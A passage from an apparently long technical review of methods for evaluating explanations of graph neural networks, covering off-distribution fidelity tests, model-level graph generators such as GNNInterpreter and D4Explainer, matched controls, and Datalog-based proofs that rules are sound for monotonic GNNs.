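To address this, they fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on graphs with the same share of edges removed. They repeat this for shares from 10% to 90% and record the test accuracy each time. After fine-tuning, deleting uninformative edges no longer reduced accuracy. On MUTAG, deleting 90% of the edges, starting with those in the correct explanation, reduced accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. On these figures, unfamiliar inputs would account for 0.07 of the drop and lost information for the rest, but elsewhere the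 paper gives the drop with fine-tuning as 28%. In this test, several popular explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, did no better than a random choice of edges.

However, fine-tuning produces a different model. If accuracy falls, the deleted edges held information that the fine-tuned model could not recover from the rest of the graph, but the original model may have relied on something else. The method is also hard to apply to the response score, because a graph generated from a class expression has no label to start with, whereas Amara and colleagues could keep each molecule's original label after deleting edges.

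In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) leave the model unchanged and alter the graphs less. They argue that a low error rate on test data guarantees sensible outputs only for typical graphs. An explanation on its own is rarely typical. In MUTAG, the accepted explanation for many mutagenic molecules is the group NO₂, which has only two edges. Zheng and colleagues delete each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, instead of deleting the whole explanation. To test whether the explanation is sufficient, they keep it whole and delete each edge outside it with a probability of 0.1. They average the change in the output over 50 random samples.

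The proof that this works measures a graph's shift by k, the number of edges by which it differs from the nearest typical graph. It assumes that the model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability (1/(k + 1))^δ, where a larger δ means reliability declines faster. With δ = 1, the probability is 1/2 when one edge differs and 1/5 when four do. Real models may not follow this formula.

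Zheng and colleagues damaged correct explanations to different degrees and checked whether each measure ranked them by amount of damage. The table gives rank correlations for the measures that delete explanation edges, and a correlation of −1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Model | Deleting the whole explanation | Deleting about 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | GCN | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| MUTAG | GCN | −0.190 | −1.000 |
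| BA-2motifs | GCN | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | GIN | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last row, both measures rank the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, even small changes to the input graph would make its outputs unreliable. The experiment also treats the planted pattern as the correct explanation, although a model may use only part of it.

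In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use the shift away from the training data to test explanations. They reason that if an explanation identifies what determines the label, a model that relies on it should perform better on unfamiliar data. They train new models with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, then test them on graphs that differ from the training graphs in some property, such as molecular weight. An explanation's score is the percentage by which this training improves balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) over ordinary training.

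The study covered 11,200 models. With GAT, a GNN that uses attention, the reported gains from correct explanations ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. With GIN, they reduced performance in two of the four splits of one molecular dataset. On TRIANGLE, a synthetic dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero because Zhang and colleagues reduced each explainer's output to one common pattern, often a simple path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so it marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect.

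The reported gains are probably too high, because each is the largest from three test splits. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to a given model. If a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the label, a faithful explanation identifies that feature, but it would get a low score because new models trained to use the feature would do badly on shifted data.

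### What an off-distribution output is evidence of

Researchers disagree about whether a model's outputs for graphs unlike its training data have any value. One view is that these outputs are not evidence of how the model treats real data. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the effect of feeding altered graphs to a GNN as "artificial evidence". The two models that differ only in how they count C-neighbours support this view, because they agree on all real nodes but give logits of 9 and 1 for a root with six C-neighbours.

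Köhler and Heindorf argue the opposite, that peaks in the output outside the training data are useful for debugging. The logit of 9 is a fact about the first model, since anyone who runs it on that graph will get the same number. Di Mauro and colleagues interpret their deletion scores in a similarly limited way. A large change shows that the output is sensitive to that operation, but does not by itself show what causes the label in the data.

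The two views are compatible because they address different questions. For the expression B ⊓ ∃r.C and the first model, the questions differ as follows.

| Question | Evidence needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model treat real nodes that satisfy the expression? | Its outputs for those nodes | Logits from −1 to 2 |
| What does it output for a root with six C-neighbours? | One generated graph | 9 |
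| Does it label every possible node that satisfies the expression positive? | A proof, or one counterexample | No, since one C-neighbour alone gives −1 |

Still, an off-distribution output can suggest a hypothesis about real data. In the first model, each C-neighbour adds 2 to the logit both inside and outside the range of the training data, so the high score correctly suggests that C-neighbours matter. One can test this by adding another C-neighbour to real nodes that already have one and measuring the change. Without this test, the inference depends on the unproven assumption that the model behaves the same way inside and outside that range.

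Unfamiliar graphs can also reveal a fault that is hard to detect with ordinary test data. In *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-of-Distribution Graphs*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a GCN to detect house-shaped patterns in graphs where most houses occurred with a star-shaped pattern. GNNExplainer indicated that the GCN relied mainly on the star, and the GCN tended to make mistakes on graphs that contained only one of the two patterns. Test data like the training data contain few such graphs, so the fault would barely affect fidelity. A generator could reveal the fault directly by producing a graph with a star but no house.

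A high output is a fault only if the label is wrong for that graph, so identifying a fault requires knowing the right label. The task definition gives the right label for a star without a house, and the fraud rule gives it for the asset account with a single intermediary that the toy model with sum aggregation wrongly flags. Neither the training data nor any stated rule determines the label for a B-node with six C-neighbours, so nobody can tell whether the logit of 9 is a mistake.

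A fault also matters more if the graph that triggers it could occur in practice. A wrong prediction for a chemically impossible molecule may never affect anyone. But in a payment network, people can open accounts and send money in patterns absent from the training data, and a fraudster who learns which patterns lower the model's output has a reason to create them.

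## Keeping generated graphs close to the data

Several research groups have tried to keep generated graphs realistic. Most of them search for a graph that gets a high output from the network for a label, and a person then infers an explanation from it. Köhler and Heindorf instead start from a stated explanation and generate graphs to test it.

The difference matters because one graph fits many rules, as in the fraud example, so any rule a person infers from it is a guess that still needs testing. With class expressions, nobody has to guess because the rule is stated before any graph is generated. But searching for the highest-scoring expression favours extreme outputs, just as searching for the highest-scoring graph does, so remedies for one search are worth trying on the other.

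### Rules written by hand

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, look for the graph to which a trained model gives the highest probability of a chosen class. They train a generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's choices to earn a higher reward. It starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom, and adds one edge at a time, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one. *PAGE* (2022) writes the reward for each step as

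reward = P(c | G) + λ₁ · (average result of m rollouts) + λ₂ · (score for obeying the rules)

where P(c | G) is the model's probability of class c for the current graph G. A rollout continues building from G, so the generator also gets credit for steps that pay off later. The rules depend on the data. An atom may not have more bonds than its valency allows, for example, and a social network may not allow two edges between the same two people.

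Such rules exclude impossible graphs but not improbable ones. For example, a chain of 30 carbon atoms breaks no valency rule. Somebody also has to write the rules, and Wang and Shen object that in many fields nobody can state them precisely enough to program. In a payment network, no rule excludes an account with six criminal contacts, even if the training data contain no such account.

### Similarity to the average graph

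Wang and Shen therefore replaced the rules with a measure of similarity that the model itself supplies. Their method, GNNInterpreter, looks for a distribution of graphs that maximises the expected value of

φ(G) + μ · cos( ψ(G), ψ̄ )

Here φ(G) is the logit for the class, ψ(G) is the graph's embedding, the vector that represents the whole graph before the model classifies it, and ψ̄ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Further terms limit the number of edges and favour connected graphs.

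The weight μ was 10 for MUTAG, the dataset of molecules, and 1 for the others. The similarity term can therefore change the objective by at most 20 on MUTAG and 2 on the others, while the logit has no upper limit. Also, if a class contains two very different kinds of graph, its average embedding may resemble neither, which would make it a poor target.

To compare GNNInterpreter with XGNN on MUTAG, Wang and Shen generated 1,000 graphs per class with each method and recorded the model's average probability for the intended class. They also ran the model on 1,000 random graphs.

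| Graphs | Probability of "mutagenic" | Probability of "non-mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN, for the class in the column heading | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| GNNInterpreter, for the class in the column heading | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.068 | 0.932 |

These figures are circular as evidence about the explanations, because both methods search for graphs with a high output for the class. A high output shows that the search worked, but not that the graph contains the features the model uses to classify real molecules. The measure can reveal a failed search. On a dataset of graphs with and without cycles, for example, XGNN's graphs for "cyclic" had an average probability of only 0.076. But when searches succeed, the measure doesn't reward a method for generating realistic graphs. The random graphs also show that the model classifies almost anything as non-mutagenic, so a graph with this label need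 not contain any distinctive pattern.

In one synthetic dataset, a graph belongs to the class "Consistent" only if the colour of every edge is the mixture of the colours at its two ends. A model with a test accuracy of 0.9963 assigned GNNInterpreter's graphs for this class an average probability of 0.968, but Wang and Shen note that the example they display breaks the colour rule and so belongs to the opposite class.

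### What happened without the similarity term

Wang and Shen tested the similarity term by removing it and generating graphs for the mutagenic class again. The logit rose significantly, but the nitro group (NO₂), which chemists associate with mutagenicity in these molecules, disappeared from the graphs. They concluded that such graphs may provide little information about how the model classifies real molecules.

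The result resembles the house experiment, in which the expressions with the highest outputs fitted the data far worse than those with outputs near 0. It comes from only two graphs per setting, for one class and one model. It also does not show whether the nitro group came back because the model uses it or because the term pulls every graph towards the average mutagenic molecule, which would contain nitro groups even if the model did not use them.

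In another experiment that helps to decide this, Wang and Shen took 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attached 15 more nodes to each, in five groups of three. Zero to five of the groups were nitro groups and the rest were random, so the number of nitro groups changed while the total number of nodes stayed the same.

| Nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs labelled mutagenic, of 1,000 | 16 | 35 | 83 | 242 | 604 | 929 |

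The model responds to nitro groups, so the similarity term did not simply add a pattern that the model ignores. But "contains a nitro group" would be a poor rule for these graphs, since graphs with a single group get the label only 3.5% of the time. This may be partly because the random surroundings are not molecules. Repeating the experiment on real non-mutagenic molecules would show how much of the threshold is due to the model and how much to the surroundings.

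### Generators trained on the data

Newer methods learn from the training data what a realistic graph looks like. They differ in how they generate graphs and in how they measure closeness to the data.

In *D4Explainer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) use diffusion. They add noise to real graphs by randomly inserting and deleting edges, and train a second network to recover the originals. To explain a class, they start from a random graph with a fixed number of nodes. At each step, the second network generates several cleaned-up candidates. The method keeps the one with the highest class probability and adds slightly less noise to it than in the step before. They recommend at least 20 candidates per step and at least 50 steps.

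They measure closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of graphs through some statistic, such as the number of neighbours per node:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are drawn from the generated graphs, y and y′ from the test graphs, and k measures how similar two graphs' statistics are. If the two sets have the same distribution, graphs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is 0. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules, the total MMD over three statistics was 0.086 for D4Explainer and 0.111 for the next best of ten methods.

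However, Chen and colleagues report this figure only for counterfactual graphs, which are real graphs with a few edges changed to alter the prediction. For graphs that explain a whole class, they measure class probability and density (the number of edges divided by the square of the number of nodes). On the mutagenicity dataset, their six-node graphs had an average class probability of 0.832, compared with 0.523 for XGNN. Molecules in that dataset average about 30 atoms, so a six-node graph is unusually small even if it came from a network trained on real molecules.

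In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) train two networks against each other. One generates graphs and the other tries to tell them from real ones. An additional term rewards the generator for a high class probability. They also found that graphs can score well on GNNInterpreter's objective without resembling real data. Two graphs for the non-mutagenic class had probabilities of nearly 100% and cosine similarities above 0.9, but neither looked like a molecule. One had almost every possible edge, and the other was little more than a chain.

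To exclude such graphs, they divide the number of edges by the number of nodes and reject any graph whose ratio is more than three standard deviations from the average for its class. For non-mutagenic molecules the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation 0.044, so the ratio must lie between 0.988 and 1.252. They then combine three quantities in a validation score:

v = ∛(s · p · d)

where s is the cosine similarity, p is the class probability and d falls from 1 towards 0 as the ratio moves away from the average. For the 100 best mutagenic graphs from each method, the mean validation score was 0.876 for GIN-Graph and 0.417 for GNNInterpreter. Since p is one of the three factors, the score is still partly circular. The ratio is also a crude measure. A ring of 20 atoms with two extra bonds across it has a ratio of 1.1 and a d of 0.90, whatever elements the atoms are.

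*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) generates counterfactual graphs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and then rebuilds it. The compressed form of each node must be one of 1,024 vectors learned from the data, which encourages the network to build graphs from familiar local structures. Closeness is measured by graph edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn one graph into another, as estimated by a second neural network. Coverage is the share of real graphs within a set distance of at least one of the counterfactual graphs chosen as the explanation. On the Mutagenicity dataset, GCFX had a coverage of 59.83%, against 53.27% for an earlier method, GCFExplainer. But the typical distance from a real molecule to the nearest chosen graph was greater for GCFX, at 0.19 against 0.15.

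A graph can be a few edits from a real molecule and still be chemically impossible. Hu and Liu show such graphs from GCFExplainer, in which a fluorine atom has four bonds or a carbon atom has six. An MMD can miss these errors too, because a set of graphs can have the right numbers of neighbours overall but assign those numbers to the wrong atoms.

For graphs with several node types, *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* adds a check against the dataset's schema, which lists the node types that each kind of edge may connect, and discards any generated graph that violates it. For example, if business accounts never pay asset accounts in the dataset, the check would discard a graph containing such a payment. The schema comes from the data, so nobody has to write it by hand.

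Models that classify nodes pose a difficulty because their training data are one large graph, while a generator of small graphs needs small examples. In the same work, Das and Heindorf obtain these examples by starting at a node of the right type and spreading at random to neighbours until the sample has the required number of nodes. An author with 40 papers can keep at most 14 of them in a sample of 15 nodes. Even if the generator reproduces the samples perfectly, its graphs will therefore differ from the full graph on which the GNN was trained, where that author has all 40 papers.

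All these methods except GCFX also pick their explanation partly for its high output. So a generator that almost always produces realistic graphs can still yield an unrealistic explanation if its few unrealistic graphs have the highest outputs.

### Nine patterns on 5,000 graphs

Wang and Shen inferred rules from generated graphs and then tested two of the rules. Their procedure comes closest in this literature to a controlled test of a stated explanation.

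The model classified graphs by the pattern they contained. To make each graph, Wang and Shen took a base graph of 10 to 100 nodes, gave every node one of five colours at random and joined a small coloured pattern to it. Four classes each had their own pattern, including a five-node one called House-X. Graphs in the fifth class, Others, contained one of the four patterns with an edge missing. The model's test accuracy was 0.9964.

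GNNInterpreter's graph for House-X got a class probability of 1 but was not the House-X pattern. Wang and Shen guessed the model's rule from what this graph and the real pattern had in common. Under this rule, the orange and red nodes have three neighbours each, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes have four neighbours each, of other colours. They found nine patterns that fit the rule, the real House-X and eight false ones. They attached each pattern to the same node of the same 5,000 base graphs, which gave 45,000 test graphs.

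| Pattern | Labelled House-X | Labelled Others | Share House-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real House-X | 4,990 | 10 | 99.8% |
| False 1 | 3,566 | 1,434 | 71% |
| False 2 | 2,749 | 2,251 | 55% |
| False 3 | 3,192 | 1,808 | 64% |
| False 4 | 3,030 | 1,970 | 61% |
| False 5 | 2,817 | 2,183 | 56% |
| False 6 | 4,403 | 597 | 88% |
| False 7 | 3,318 | 1,682 | 66% |
| False 8 | 3,304 | 1,696 | 66% |

The correct label for every graph with a false pattern is Others, so the model was wrong on 66% of them. Its accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal this weakness. The study also avoids two problems of Köhler and Heindorf's generator. It places the patterns in surroundings like those the model was trained on, and it uses the same base graphs each time, so differences between the rows must come from the patterns.

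Wang and Shen take the result as strong support for their rule. It supports the claim that the model accepts many patterns that fit the rule, but it also shows that the rule is incomplete. If only the rule mattered, the eight false patterns would have done as well as the real one. The model must also respond to some other difference between these patterns, and to something in the base graphs, since the same false pattern succeeded on some graphs and failed on others.

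Their test of a rule for another class, Complete-4, shows this more clearly. The rule was that every node of the pattern has three neighbours of other colours. Six false patterns that fit the rule got the label on 2,969 to 3,033 of the 5,000 base graphs, and the real pattern got it on all 5,000. But a seventh false pattern got it on only two. The rule is almost never sufficient for that pattern, but the average over all eight patterns, 57%, hides this. A response score that averages over different graphs for one expression can hide failures in the same way.

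### What a matched control would add

The study includes no patterns that break the rule, so it cannot show whether the model accepts the false patterns because they fit the rule or because it accepts any dense cluster of five colours. If patterns that break the rule also got the label on 3,300 base graphs, the rule would explain nothing, but if they got it on only 50, fitting the rule would clearly matter.

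The dataset provides a rough version of this control. Every edge of House-X touches at least one node whose number of neighbours the rule fixes, so removing any edge breaks the rule. The five classes are equally common, and a quarter of the graphs in Others contain House-X with an edge missing, so these make up about 5% of all graphs. The model mislabels 0.36% of test graphs. Even if all its errors fell on this 5%, it would mislabel only about 7% of them, compared with 66% of false patterns that fit the rule. This comparison supports the rule, but the model learned to reject such near-misses from many training examples. It may reject rule-breaking patterns that it has never seen less reliably.

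A matched control is a pattern that breaks the rule but otherwise resembles one that satisfies it. It has the same number of nodes and edges and, where possible, the same types, and it is attached at the same place in the same graph. The difference between the network's outputs for the two patterns is then averaged over many base graphs. Effects that both patterns share, such as making the graph larger, largely cancel out.

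For class expressions, changing a single type often gives a suitable control. The control for A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) could be an asset account that pays a business account that pays a personal account instead of a criminal one. In the toy model with sum aggregation, the root's logit is −1 in the generated graph and −3 in the control. The criminal contact therefore raises the logit by 2, which could decide the label for an account whose other transfers bring it close to the threshold. Without the control, the expression would look like a bad explanation because the model rejects the generated graph.

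The two invented models for B-nodes show why the comparison should include a control as well as the unchanged graph. One adds 2 to the logit for each C-neighbour, and the other adds 8 times the share of neighbours that are C-nodes. The table starts from a real B-node with one A-neighbour and five D-neighbours.

| Change | Logit, counting neighbours | Logit, averaging over neighbours |
|---|---|---|
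| None | −2 | −2.33 |
| Add a D-neighbour (control) | −2 | −2.43 |
| Add a C-neighbour | 0 | −1.29 |
| Replace a D-neighbour with a C-neighbour | 0 | −1 |

When the network averages over neighbours, adding any neighbour dilutes the others. In the control, this dilution lowers the logit by 0.1. Adding the C-neighbour raises the logit by 1.05 relative to the unchanged node and by 1.14 relative to the control. Replacing a neighbour avoids the dilution and keeps the total at six, as in the training data. But a replacement can remove something that another part of the expression requires, so one has to check again that the expression is true.

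No control can match on every property. For example, if a rule requires a node to have at least three neighbours, any pattern that breaks it must differ in the number of neighbours. A rule with several parts also needs several controls, each breaking one part, because a control that breaks them all cannot show which part mattered. Hu and Liu describe a procedure that would produce many such controls. To make the negative class of a synthetic dataset, they took the patterns that define the positive class and added edges, deleted edges or changed node types until none of those patterns remained.

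Yue and colleagues instead deleted the patterns altogether from graphs in the same kind of dataset. The share of graphs that their model assigned to the original classes fell from at least 99% to at most 0.17%, so something in each pattern was necessary for classifying those graphs as before. But this doesn't show that a model needs the whole pattern, because Wang and Shen's model mistook the false patterns for real ones most of the time.

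### Remedies for the response score

Nobody has yet tested these ideas on the response score itself, but their strengths and costs are fairly clear.

**Limits on neighbours.** The simplest remedy is to forbid any generated node to have more neighbours of a given type than a node of its type had in the training data. This requires only a short table of maxima, which an organisation could share even if it could not share the graph. In the invented model that counts neighbours, the limit of two C-neighbours and one A-neighbour would cap the logit at 2, the highest value on real nodes. Without the limit, six C-neighbours produce a logit of 9. For the model that averages, the limit doesn't fix the main problem, because a root with a single C-neighbour is within the limit and still gets a logit of 5. Requiring a minimum number of neighbours would help, but the generator would then have to choose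 the types of the extra neighbours. Because each count is limited separately, the generator can also produce combinations of counts that never occur in the data.

One can start with a node of the right type in a real graph and add whatever the expression requires that the node lacks. Adding edges to existing nodes that already satisfy the inner parts of the expression would also give the new neighbours realistic surroundings. The altered node is guaranteed to satisfy an EL expression, but for an ALCQ expression one has to check afterwards that it does.

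Planting supports the shortest correct description of a house better than the original generator does. This may be because the model's embeddings of isolated patterns, even correct ones, lie far from those of all the real graphs, as Yue and colleagues found. But planting requires real graphs and makes the score depend on which nodes one starts from. A planted neighbour also changes the node, so the result describes altered real nodes, not the real nodes that already satisfy the expression.

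Matched controls at least double the number of model runs, and somebody has to decide what counts as a match. But they measure how much the condition changes the output, which neither the response score nor fidelity does. They do not remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs when the condition itself makes a graph unfamiliar. For example, comparing six C-neighbours with six D-neighbours would still show a 12-point difference in the model that counts neighbours, although no real node has six C-neighbours. Fine-tuning the model on altered graphs, or altering only a few edges at a time, addresses that problem but has the drawbacks described earlier.

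**Reweighting.** One can also keep the generator and give more weight to graphs that resemble the data. If P(g) and Q(g) are the probabilities of a graph g among real nodes that satisfy the expression and among generated ones, then

average under P = average under Q of [ P(g)/Q(g) · f(g) ]

A classifier trained to tell real graphs from generated ones can estimate the unknown ratio P(g)/Q(g). If the training set has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives g a probability c of being real, the ratio is about c/(1 − c).

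The formula holds only if the generator can produce every graph that occurs in the data, and Köhler and Heindorf's cannot. It builds only one graph from B ⊓ ∃to.A, which would have a weight close to 0 in the house data, and weighting cannot add the missing graphs. Even with a more varied generator, a few graphs may have most of the total weight. If one of 100 graphs has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.5 each, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over four graphs, by the usual estimate (Σw)²/Σw².

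**Learned generators.** A generator trained on the data could supply varied and realistic surroundings. Existing generators for class-level explanations do not take a class expression as input, so one would have to generate graphs freely and keep those with a node that satisfies the expression. This works for any expression, including those with "not" and counting, but if one graph in 1,000 qualifies, 100 usable graphs require about 100,000 attempts. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) moves towards controlling the generator directly by giving it concepts as input. In that paper, a concept is a cluster of similar substructures in the internal vectors of a GNN that produces its own explanations. Cluster membership depends on distance, so it offers no guarantee like the one that Köhler and Heindorf's procedure gives for a formula.

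A learned generator also adds its own errors to the score. If it rarely produces some kind of real graph, the score will give that kind too little weight, and the model's outputs won't show the omission. The generator also learns the same coincidences as the model. If it were trained on Fan and colleagues' data, it would rarely separate houses from stars, so its graphs would seldom show that the model relied on the star.

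All attempts at realism share a drawback. The closer the generated graphs are to the data, the closer the mean response score is to the model's average logit on real nodes that satisfy the expression, which anyone with enough such nodes can calculate without a generator. Realistic graphs are therefore most useful when the data are confidential or few real nodes satisfy the expression, and least useful for finding unexpected behaviour, which was Köhler and Heindorf's best reason for departing from the data.

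Wang and Shen's study suggests a compromise, because its false patterns were new to the model but appeared in familiar surroundings. It found tens of thousands of errors, confirmed by the class definitions, in a model with an accuracy above 99%. A response score could likewise vary the part of the graph that the expression describes and take the rest from real data.

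## When generated graphs can prove a rule

A rule is sound for a model if the model assigns the rule's label to every node that satisfies its condition, in every possible graph. Soundness is the strongest claim a high response score might suggest. No average over sampled graphs can prove it, but for some models it is enough to check a short list of small graphs.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) provided the basis for such a check. The check works for monotonic models, whose output for a label never falls when nodes, edges or facts are added. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) applied the check to a popular kind of GNN and also gave a way to prove that a model has no sound rules.

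### Rules in Datalog

Both papers write rules in Datalog, a language of if-then rules about facts. The fact B(b) means that b is a business account, and t(a, b) means that a pays b, so a set of facts is another way to write down a graph. A rule has variables in place of particular nodes. To translate an EL expression, give each node of its tree a variable, write one fact for each type and each edge, and make the label the conclusion. For example, A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) becomes

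A(x) ∧ t(x, y) ∧ B(y) ∧ t(y, z) ∧ C(z) → Fraud(x)

Two variables may stand for the same node unless the rule contains an inequality such as y ≠ z. Inequalities let Datalog express "at least two", which EL cannot express. Several rules with the same conclusion express "or", but plain Datalog has no "not" and no "all neighbours". *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) connects a broader family of GNNs to rules that allow "not".

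For a graph G, let T_r(G) be the set of labels that rule r derives and T_M(G) the set that the model predicts. The rule is sound if

T_r(G) ⊆ T_M(G) for every graph G

A single exception makes a rule unsound, however rare it is, whereas a mean response score can be high despite many exceptions.

### A rule with four mergings

The toy model with sum aggregation is monotonic on payment networks, which becomes clear when its two layers are combined into one formula:

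logit = 2n₂ + n₁ − c − 3

Here n₂ is the number of two-step routes from the account to a criminal account, n₁ is the number of criminal accounts it pays directly, and c is 1 if the account is itself criminal and 0 otherwise. Account a has two such routes and pays no criminal account directly, so its logit is 4 − 3 = 1. Adding accounts and transfers cannot lower n₁ or n₂, and an account's type is fixed, so the logit can never fall.

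Now take a rule that mentions two business accounts with criminal contacts:

A(x) ∧ t(x, y₁) ∧ B(y₁) ∧ t(y₁, z₁) ∧ C(z₁) ∧ t(x, y₂) ∧ B(y₂) ∧ t(y₂, z₂) ∧ C(z₂) → Fraud(x)

The check builds the smallest graphs that satisfy the condition. It starts with one node per variable, then builds another graph for each permitted way of merging variables into a single node. Each account has one type, so the only possible merges here are y₁ with y₂ and z₁ with z₂, which gives four graphs in total.

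| Business accounts | Criminal accounts | Routes from x | Logit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate | separate | 2 | 1 |
| separate | merged | 2 | 1 |
| merged | separate | 2 | 1 |
| merged | merged | 1 | −1 |

The last graph is three accounts in a row. It satisfies the condition, but the model doesn't label x fraudulent, so the rule is unsound. Adding the inequality y₁ ≠ y₂ forbids the last two mergings, and the model labels x fraudulent in both remaining graphs. This proves that the model flags every asset account that pays two different business accounts with criminal contacts, whatever else the graph contains.

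Köhler and Heindorf's generator decides by coin flip whether to merge nodes, so it produces only some of these graphs. From the EL expression with two copies of ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C), it would build the failing graph half the time and never the graph in the third row. If the model counts neighbours but not repeated edges, the mean logit would be 0, and a reader could not tell from it that a single inequality separates a sound rule from an unsound one.

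The number of mergings grows quickly with the length of the rule. Without restrictions, three variables can merge in 5 ways, five in 52 and twelve in 4,213,597, counting the case with no merging. Types reduce this number considerably. If each node has one type and the twelve variables include three of each of four types, there are only 5⁴ = 625 mergings.

### Why passing every merging is a proof

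Suppose a monotonic model assigns the label in every graph that the check builds. The rule then holds for all graphs, for the following reasons:

1. Take any graph G in which some node v satisfies the condition. One can then assign a node of G to each variable so that x stands for v and the whole condition is true.
2. Group the variables that stand for the same node. This grouping is one of the permitted mergings, so the check has already built a graph for it.
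3. Apart from the names of its nodes, that small graph is identical to a part of G. A GNN's output does not depend on names, so the model would label v if this part were the whole graph.
4. The rest of G only adds nodes, edges and facts. The output is monotonic, so it cannot fall, and the model also labels v in G.

If the model fails on one of the small graphs, that graph is a counterexample because it satisfies the condition. So for a monotonic model, the check always either proves or refutes the rule. For other models, a failure still refutes the rule, but a pass shows only how the model behaves on the graphs checked, because the fourth step no longer holds.

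Every merging has to be tried with sum aggregation because merging two neighbours can lower the sum. This problem doesn't arise with maximum aggregation, since every neighbour in the unmerged graph has a counterpart in the merged one, and with non-negative weights the counterpart's values are at least as high. If a monotonic model uses only maximum aggregation and the rule has no inequalities, testing the unmerged graph is enough to check whether the rule holds. For an EL expression, Köhler and Heindorf's generator builds this graph, a tree, when every coin lands tails, so a single generated graph can prove the rule.

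### Which models are monotonic

Tena Cucala and colleagues give conditions that guarantee monotonicity. Every weight that multiplies a node's own vector or its neighbours' vectors must be non-negative, but the added constants, such as the toy model's −3, can be negative. Each layer must aggregate with a maximum, a sum or a sum of the k largest values. The activation function must never decrease or return a negative number, a requirement that ReLU meets. The model must assign the label when the final value reaches a threshold.

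The check itself only requires running the model, but proving monotonicity in this way requires access to the weights.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The toy model violates them because its second layer multiplies the node's own value by −1, yet it is monotonic on payment networks. Morris and colleagues therefore examine each label separately, tracing the components of the vectors through the layers. If a component depends, with non-negative weights, on components that can only rise when facts are added, then it can only rise too. The same is true if it depends, with a negative weight, on a component of the node's own vector that can only fall. A model can therefore have sound rules for some labels even if its output for other labels is not monotonic.

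A sound rule gives a sufficient condition for the label. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that a finite set of rules can reproduce a model's predictions exactly on every graph if the model is monotonic and has an unbounded activation function. Such a set also gives the necessary conditions.

This result is surprising because a sum can include any number of neighbours. The proof shows that, beyond some number, further neighbours cannot change the label. In the toy model, an asset account gets a positive logit exactly when 2n₂ + n₁ is at least 4, where n₂ is the number of routes to criminal accounts and n₁ is the number of direct payments to criminals. Two routes are enough, as are one route and two direct payments, or four direct payments. Further routes raise the logit without changing the label.

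In *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2026) turned this into practical algorithms. One quickly finds a short, sound rule that explains a single prediction. Another extracted a complete set of rules for several of their trained models.

### How extra neighbours defeat every rule

Negative weights can make all rules for a label unsound. The earlier model for B-nodes starts from −3 and adds 2 for each C-neighbour and 1 for each A-neighbour. If it also subtracted 0.01 for each D-neighbour, a node with six C-neighbours would have a logit of 9, but adding 901 D-neighbours would lower it to −0.01. The node would still have six C-neighbours, so any rule that required only those would fail. A stricter condition would only increase the number of D-neighbours needed to make the logit negative, and adding them cannot make a Datalog condition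 false.

Morris and colleagues extend this argument to models with several layers. For two layers, they attach one new node b to the root and d identical new nodes to b, so information flows from the d nodes through b to the root. Once d is large enough, the value that determines the root's label is a fixed number plus d times a slope. If the slope is negative, a large enough d brings the value below the threshold.

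The slope can be calculated directly from the weights, starting with a vector of zeros and ones for the d nodes and an edge type for each layer. The calculation multiplies the vector by the first layer's neighbour weights, applies ReLU, then multiplies the result by the second layer's neighbour weights. If the entry for the label is negative, no Datalog rule that concludes that label is sound. The proof assumes sum aggregation, ReLU in every layer before the last, and a model that does not always predict the label.

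Trying every combination is usually impractical, so Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random ones for each model. Finding a negative slope is conclusive, but a random sample could miss one that exists.

### Accurate models without sound rules

They tested R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each edge type, on knowledge graphs, which are incomplete collections of facts. The model's task is to predict the missing facts. R-GCN can divide a sum by the number of neighbours, but the tested version used plain sums.

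To know which rules a model should learn, they applied a set of known rules to facts from WordNet, a database of English words, and Freebase, a database of general knowledge, and added the conclusions to the data. Each rule has the form R(x, y) → S(x, y) in the "hierarchy" datasets and R(x, y) → R(y, x) in the "symmetry" datasets. The "large hierarchy" datasets contain many more conclusions, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.

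They trained two-layer models with ten random seeds, once in the standard way and once with all negative weights set to zero after every training step. The table gives test accuracy and the share of planted rules that were sound for the non-negative models. This share was always zero for the standard models. The last two rows are mixed datasets, where the share covers only the planted rules without "not".

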